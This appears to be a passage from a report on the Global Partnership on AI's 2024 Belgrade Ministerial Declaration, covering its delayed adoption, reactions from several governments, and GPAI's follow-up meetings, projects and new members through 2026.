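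Another unnamed delegation stated in writing how it interpreted the word "gender". It used the definition in Article 7(3) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, where gender means "the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society". It also linked the Declaration's mention of gender gaps to equality before the law and non-discrimination. The note applies only to that delegation and left the Declaration unchanged. Presumably the government wanted to rule out broader meanings, such as gender identity, without delaying the other delegations.

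One delegation then asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. It was almost certainly the EU, because Begović told reporters that afternoon that an EU administrative procedure was still outstanding. She proposed that the Declaration would count as adopted once every delegation had finished its internal procedures, and that the Secretariat would then publish it. The other delegations agreed. The ministers left Belgrade with an agreed text that they had not yet adopted, even though the programme had listed the session as "GPAI Ministerial Council and adoption of the declaration".

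The rest of the adoption process took place in Brussels. The Declaration went to EU governments' working party on telecommunications for its meeting of 10 December, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Ministerial Declaration of the Summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 18 December, a committee of the member states' deputy ambassadors to the EU decided to put it to a written procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration* (2024) set a deadline of noon the next day for governments to answer yes or no. All of them voted yes, and the Council closed the procedure on 19 December.

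The EU had approved July's New Delhi declaration by the same procedure, which the Council of the European Union completed on 26 July, about three weeks after the meeting. The delay in approving the Belgrade text therefore does not suggest that the EU had doubts about it.

Serbia's science ministry announced the formal adoption on 26 December. According to the Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, 44 member states and the EU had consented. Under the rule agreed in Belgrade, adoption did not depend on an announcement, so if the EU was the last to consent, the Declaration was adopted on 19 December.

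The 44 include the eight countries with no head of delegation at the Council. Four of them, Austria, Finland, Latvia and Spain, had approved the text in Brussels as EU members. This is good evidence that they supported it, though not quite the same as consenting separately within GPAI. For the other four, Chile, Costa Rica, Iceland and New Zealand, the evidence is Serbia's announcement, which is probably correct because GPAI could hardly have published a consensus text in its members' name if one of them had objected.

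The published Declaration is still dated 4 December, and none of the official documents explains why. The most likely reason is that delegations agreed on the wording that day and the later approvals did not change it. EU governments, for example, could only accept or reject the text as it stood. The Declaration also opens with the statement that ministers "met in Belgrade, Serbia on 3-4 December 2024", so a date in late December would look odd.

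### Reactions

Serbia's government was the most enthusiastic. Begović called the adoption a major diplomatic success, and Tanjug (2024) quoted her as saying that 44 countries had adopted "a declaration put forward by our country". Serbia presented the draft as chair, but her description leaves out the other members who negotiated it. Badža later called the Declaration a "pioneering document" whose principles Serbia had followed in its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. Vučević had told the summit on its first day that Serbia was already preparing that strategy.

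Ivan Ivančin, the state secretary who led Slovakia's delegation, looked ahead to his country's turn as host and said it wanted to continue its "leading role" in the global management of AI, according to RTVS's *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*. His ministry was careful about the Declaration, reporting only that members had agreed on the text.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources welcomed the Declaration as a continuation of Australia's domestic work. It was particularly interested in a credible international evidence base on AI, which it linked to its own aim of inclusive AI adoption. This was a modest but realistic reason to support the text, since ministers mostly promised research.

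The OECD published a short notice, the OECD's *GPAI Belgrade Declaration* (2024), which describes the event and links to the text without assessing either.

UNDP wrote mainly about its own panel. The Canadian and British diplomats there praised GPAI as a forum for international cooperation, and the French ambassador, Pierre Cochard, said France and Serbia could work together on regulating AI as well as using it. UNDP's article does not discuss the Declaration, and as a co-organiser, UNDP was poorly placed to judge the summit.

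Independent commentary is very scarce. No critical article about the summit has surfaced from N1, Danas or Nova, the obvious Serbian outlets to check for a view independent of the government, though they may have covered it in Serbian without attracting wider notice. Energy Portal, a Serbian trade site, reported Begović's remarks without questioning them.

The closest thing to outside analysis is the article in Nhan Dan, which used the summit as an occasion to discuss AI governance in general. Nhan Dan pointed out that developing countries lack the money and expertise to build safe AI systems, and that countries understand and apply ethical principles differently. It singled out the Bletchley Declaration as a pioneering commitment and did not mention the Belgrade declaration.

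## What GPAI did after Belgrade

GPAI's ministers met again in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before France's AI Action Summit opened. They took part in that summit as they had promised in Belgrade, the first of their promises there to come due.

### The Paris meeting

According to the Government of Serbia, foreign ministers Jean-Noël Barrot of France, Marko Đurić of Serbia and Juraj Blanár of Slovakia were to open the session. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, an account of Romania's part in the meeting, lists the closing speakers as French president Emmanuel Macron, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and the OECD's Mathias Cormann. France had also invited 20 states, the UN, the African Union and several other international bodies.

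The article reads like a ministry press release, so its figure of over 50 ministers may be too high. Even so, Paris seems to have drawn far more senior people than the Belgrade Council, where only two heads of delegation were certainly full ministers. This is probably because the AI Action Summit brought 28 heads of state and government to the city. Latvia, for example, had no head of delegation at the Belgrade Council but planned to send a minister to Paris. According to the Latvian Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development's *Minister Press Information*, she would pay particular attention to AI safety and misinformation. The Belgrade Declaration does not mention misinformation.

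The Paris meeting was probably not a formal session of the Council. The French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) calls it an "informal" ministerial meeting, and the next Council was due in Bratislava. The ministry's main news from the meeting was progress on enlargement, with seven countries expressing interest in joining: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda.

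The AI Action Summit in Paris ended on 11 February with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. US vice president J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation", while the British government cited "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Both countries had sent delegations to Belgrade, where members agreed to promote AI that is, among other things, ethical and inclusive. The American delegation there represented the Biden administration, which Donald Trump's replaced in January. Refusing to sign in Paris did not breach the Belgrade Declaration, which did not commit members to the Paris statement. The American refusal does show that a new government may not accept the kind of text its predecessor supported.

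GPAI itself is listed as a signatory of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, under its French initials, PMIA. This is odd because GPAI works by consensus and two of its members refused to sign. The list does not show who signed on GPAI's behalf or whether the members had approved the signature.

### Serbia's year as co-chair

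Đurić did most of Serbia's public speaking in Paris, although Begović also took part, according to the Serbian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Đurić* (2025). He largely used the meeting to promote Serbia. In the Government of Serbia's *Serbia among pioneers in development of new technologies*, he said the country was "open for business" and hoped the chairmanship would help it become known as a technological pioneer. When he met Barrot that day, they also discussed Expo 2027, Serbia's bid to join the EU and Kosovo, according to the Serbian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister Đurić with the head of French diplomacy, Barrot* (2025).

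Đurić also said that Serbia chaired GPAI "together with France and Slovakia". France hosted the meeting, but the co-chairs for 2025 were Serbia and Slovakia.

Begović went further and told Tanjug (2025) that Serbia had played "a leading role" in Paris. She said partners had thanked Serbia for "all these initiatives" but did not name any. The Romanian account lists Serbia and Slovakia as hosts beside France, so Serbia did have some part in running the meeting, but she is the only source for the claim that it led. The French foreign ministry did not mention Serbia in its short summary of the meeting.

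There is no public record of what Serbia proposed or settled in the Plenary or the Steering Group, so this part of its work is harder to judge. Its only specific task on record after Paris is helping to prepare the Bratislava summit.

Serbia also changed government about a third of the way through its year as co-chair. In the new cabinet, which took office in April 2025, Béla Bálint replaced Begović as science minister and Đurić remained foreign minister. Bálint would have been the obvious person to take over Begović's GPAI role, but no available source shows whether he did.

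### The plan for Bratislava

For a while, the promised meeting in Bratislava looked certain to go ahead. Michal Ilko, a senior official at Slovakia's informatisation ministry, told a technology conference that his country would host the next ministerial summit "after successful negotiations", according to ITAPA's *Opening speech*.

In a note of 22 May 2025, Slovakia told other EU governments that the summit would take place on 25 and 26 November and that GPAI and the OECD had completed their procedures for it (Council of the European Union, *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council*, 2025). The summit would include a ministerial Council, and a "Ministerial Bureau" of Serbia and Slovakia would advise on its organisation and content. Ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" that welcomed GPAI's recent work and gave general directions for 2026.

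The draft programme was more technical than the Belgrade Declaration. On the first day participants would discuss what AI systems can do now and might do in future, then the computing power, energy and cooling they need, and the data, models and open-source software behind them. The second day would cover:

- investment in AI and how to measure it;
- safety throughout an AI system's lifecycle, with presentations on GPAI's project on the safety of generative AI and on the AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks reported harms and hazards;
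- ways to share the benefits with emerging and developing countries;
- agriculture, jobs and professions.

Slovakia expected the agenda to change before November, but as it stood, ministers would have discussed advanced AI more fully than they had in the Belgrade text.

Bratislava hosted a different large AI event that week, with the OECD's backing. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, says the Bratislava AI Forum of 24 to 26 November combined a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. The Forum also marked 25 years of Slovak membership of the OECD. According to *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (Ščepánová, 2025), the organisers were the OECD and Slovakia's education ministry. The informatisation ministry, by contrast, had represented Slovakia at the Belgrade Council.

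The ministers at the forum were there to discuss education, but the forum could easily be mistaken for the planned GPAI summit. It covered the same dates, and Cormann attended, as did ministers and officials from nearly 40 countries, according to TASR's *Drucker* (2025). Slovak president Peter Pellegrini did not mention GPAI in his opening speech, *Príhovor prezidenta SR pri príležitosti otvorenia High-Level Summitu o umelej inteligencii* (President of the Slovak Republic, 2025). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, also spoke, and the heading of her speech, *The transformative power of AI* (2025), describes the event as a forum on "artificial intelligence and education".

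No record has surfaced of a GPAI Council meeting in Bratislava in 2025, of a decision to postpone or cancel one, or of a Bratislava Declaration. Three weeks after the forum, Slovakia's informatisation ministry (MIRRI SR) published its plans for AI in *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025). The document cited Slovakia's active part in GPAI as a way to influence international rules and learn from other countries, but did not mention hosting a summit.

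### The 2026 Council

The next recorded Council meeting took place in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. South Korea and Singapore had taken over as co-chairs. Singapore, like former co-chair Serbia, is not an OECD member. India hosted the meeting but was not a co-chair.

The meeting produced a summary statement by the co-chairs, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea, instead of the usual declaration, and no source explains why. A summary carries less weight because the chairs are reporting what they heard and other governments do not have to adopt the wording.

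GPAI (2026) mentions the Belgrade Declaration once, reporting that ministers and heads of delegation highlighted how the partnership, guided by the Declaration, had built "important bridges between research and AI policy development". This is real credit, since the later chairs had no obvious reason to flatter Serbia. But they gave no example of work that GPAI had started or changed because of the Declaration, and they had no newer ministerial declaration to cite.

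South Korea's science ministry gave DigitalToday a slightly different account of the discussion, saying participants agreed on the importance of accountable AI systems, stable access to computing infrastructure and better implementation of policy. Before the Council, Bae also discussed AI policy with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office. The United States is still on the OECD's list of GPAI members, so its refusal to sign in Paris did not lead to a break with the partnership.

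### Which Belgrade topics members took up

The co-chairs listed six "key projects" that members wanted GPAI to pursue. Three of the eight Belgrade topics have a clear match among them.

| Belgrade topic | Closest project in February 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable agriculture | AI's effect on agriculture and other priority sectors | Clear |
| Risk identification and mitigation | Hiroshima reporting framework; catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI | Clear |
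| Global AI divides | AI Policy Toolkit; data on computing capacity | Clear |
| Employment and labour | Analysis of agentic AI | Indirect |
| Data governance and privacy | None named | None |
| Intellectual property | None named | None |
| Environmental impacts | None named | None |
| Biotechnology | None named | None |

The work on risk relies mostly on disclosure. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, has a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under its reporting framework, participating organisations report how they reduce risks, so that outsiders can compare them. In New Delhi, members wanted to make the framework easier to use and persuade more organisations to take part. They also wanted to add open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of methods for building and checking trustworthy AI.

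The AI Policy Toolkit most closely matches what ministers said about global divides. It is meant to help governments, especially in the Global South, turn the OECD AI Principles into policies, with self-assessment tools and advice suited to each region. Costa Rica led the initiative, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*.

These matches do not prove that the Declaration shaped the work. Cormann had already announced the toolkit in his opening speech in Belgrade, the day before ministers agreed on the text, and the Hiroshima process was older. Agentic AI (systems that can do tasks with some independence) is not on the ministers' list of topics. The list was loose enough to cover work already under way, and GPAI could add to it whenever members' interests changed.

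The co-chairs named only the main projects, so a topic they left out has not necessarily been dropped. OECD.AI, the website that carries GPAI's work, still has sections on data governance and the environmental impact of computing. The absence of biotechnology is more telling, because it was the topic most likely to have come from Serbia. It appears in neither the 2026 list nor the draft programme for Bratislava, which was to be prepared with Serbia's advice, though it could still fall under "other priority sectors".

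Some of the projects had produced results by late 2026. In September the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a paper on how organisations develop, use and govern AI agents, based on interviews across several regions and industries. The paper carries both the GPAI label and one for AI and work, so GPAI had given employment some attention. By November organisations were submitting reports under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework, and *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of articles analysing those reports.

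The OECD.AI page *From dialogue to delivery* shows that the toolkit was also online by then. Governments can use it to map their existing policies, choose priorities and look up examples from elsewhere. The same site has an index of countries' progress in implementing the OECD Recommendation. Cormann had promised both in Belgrade, so his speech was a better guide to what followed than the Declaration. These publications also fit the ministers' promise to share GPAI's work widely, although the OECD had been publishing such material since long before that promise.

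### Malta and Saudi Arabia

In New Delhi, the co-chairs welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, bringing membership to 46 countries and the EU. Malta had announced its interest in joining a year earlier in Paris. Saudi Arabia was not among the seven countries the French ministry named, though Begović said she had met the head of its Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority there. Nothing suggests that Serbia sponsored the Saudi application.

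These first two entrants are both high-income countries, so they do little to fulfil the ministers' hope of attracting developing and emerging economies. In Paris, Cambodia, Morocco and Rwanda had all expressed interest in joining, but none is on the OECD's current list of members. The OECD does not publish applications, so they may have been turned down, may still be waiting or may never have applied.

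Saudi Arabia's entry is harder to reconcile with GPAI's stated values. Applicants must show "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", both at home and abroad. Saudi courts have given people long prison sentences for posts on social media, which makes the condition difficult to meet at home if it is read broadly.

On a narrower reading, the condition concerns a country's work on AI, not its overall human rights record, so a government could cite its AI policies and its adherence to the OECD Recommendation. The conditions also do not require an applicant to be a democracy, although ministers named democracy among their shared values in the Belgrade preamble.

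There is a reasonable case for admitting Saudi Arabia anyway. It is GPAI's first Arab member, and the co-chairs wanted "a diversity of national and regional perspectives". Membership also commits the Saudi government to principles that other members can hold it to, at least in discussion. But neither GPAI nor any member government appears to have explained how it judged the human rights condition. No existing member used its power to block the application, and no published objection has surfaced.

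### Later in 2026

Saudi Arabia first took part as a member at GPAI's fifth Plenary, held at the OECD's headquarters in Paris from 9 to 11 June 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the meeting, *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026), relies on the Saudi Press Agency and mentions no decisions. There is no public record of another Council meeting by early December 2026.

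Serbia meanwhile joined a second international AI body. On 16 July 2026, it and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. Brazil, another GPAI member, also signed, as did Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

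Nineteen months after hosting GPAI's ministers, Serbia had become a founding member of China's alternative to GPAI. This did not break any promise made in Belgrade, where ministers had said they wanted to work more closely with organisations outside GPAI. But it fits poorly with the original American aim, as Wyckoff describes it, of using GPAI to isolate China.
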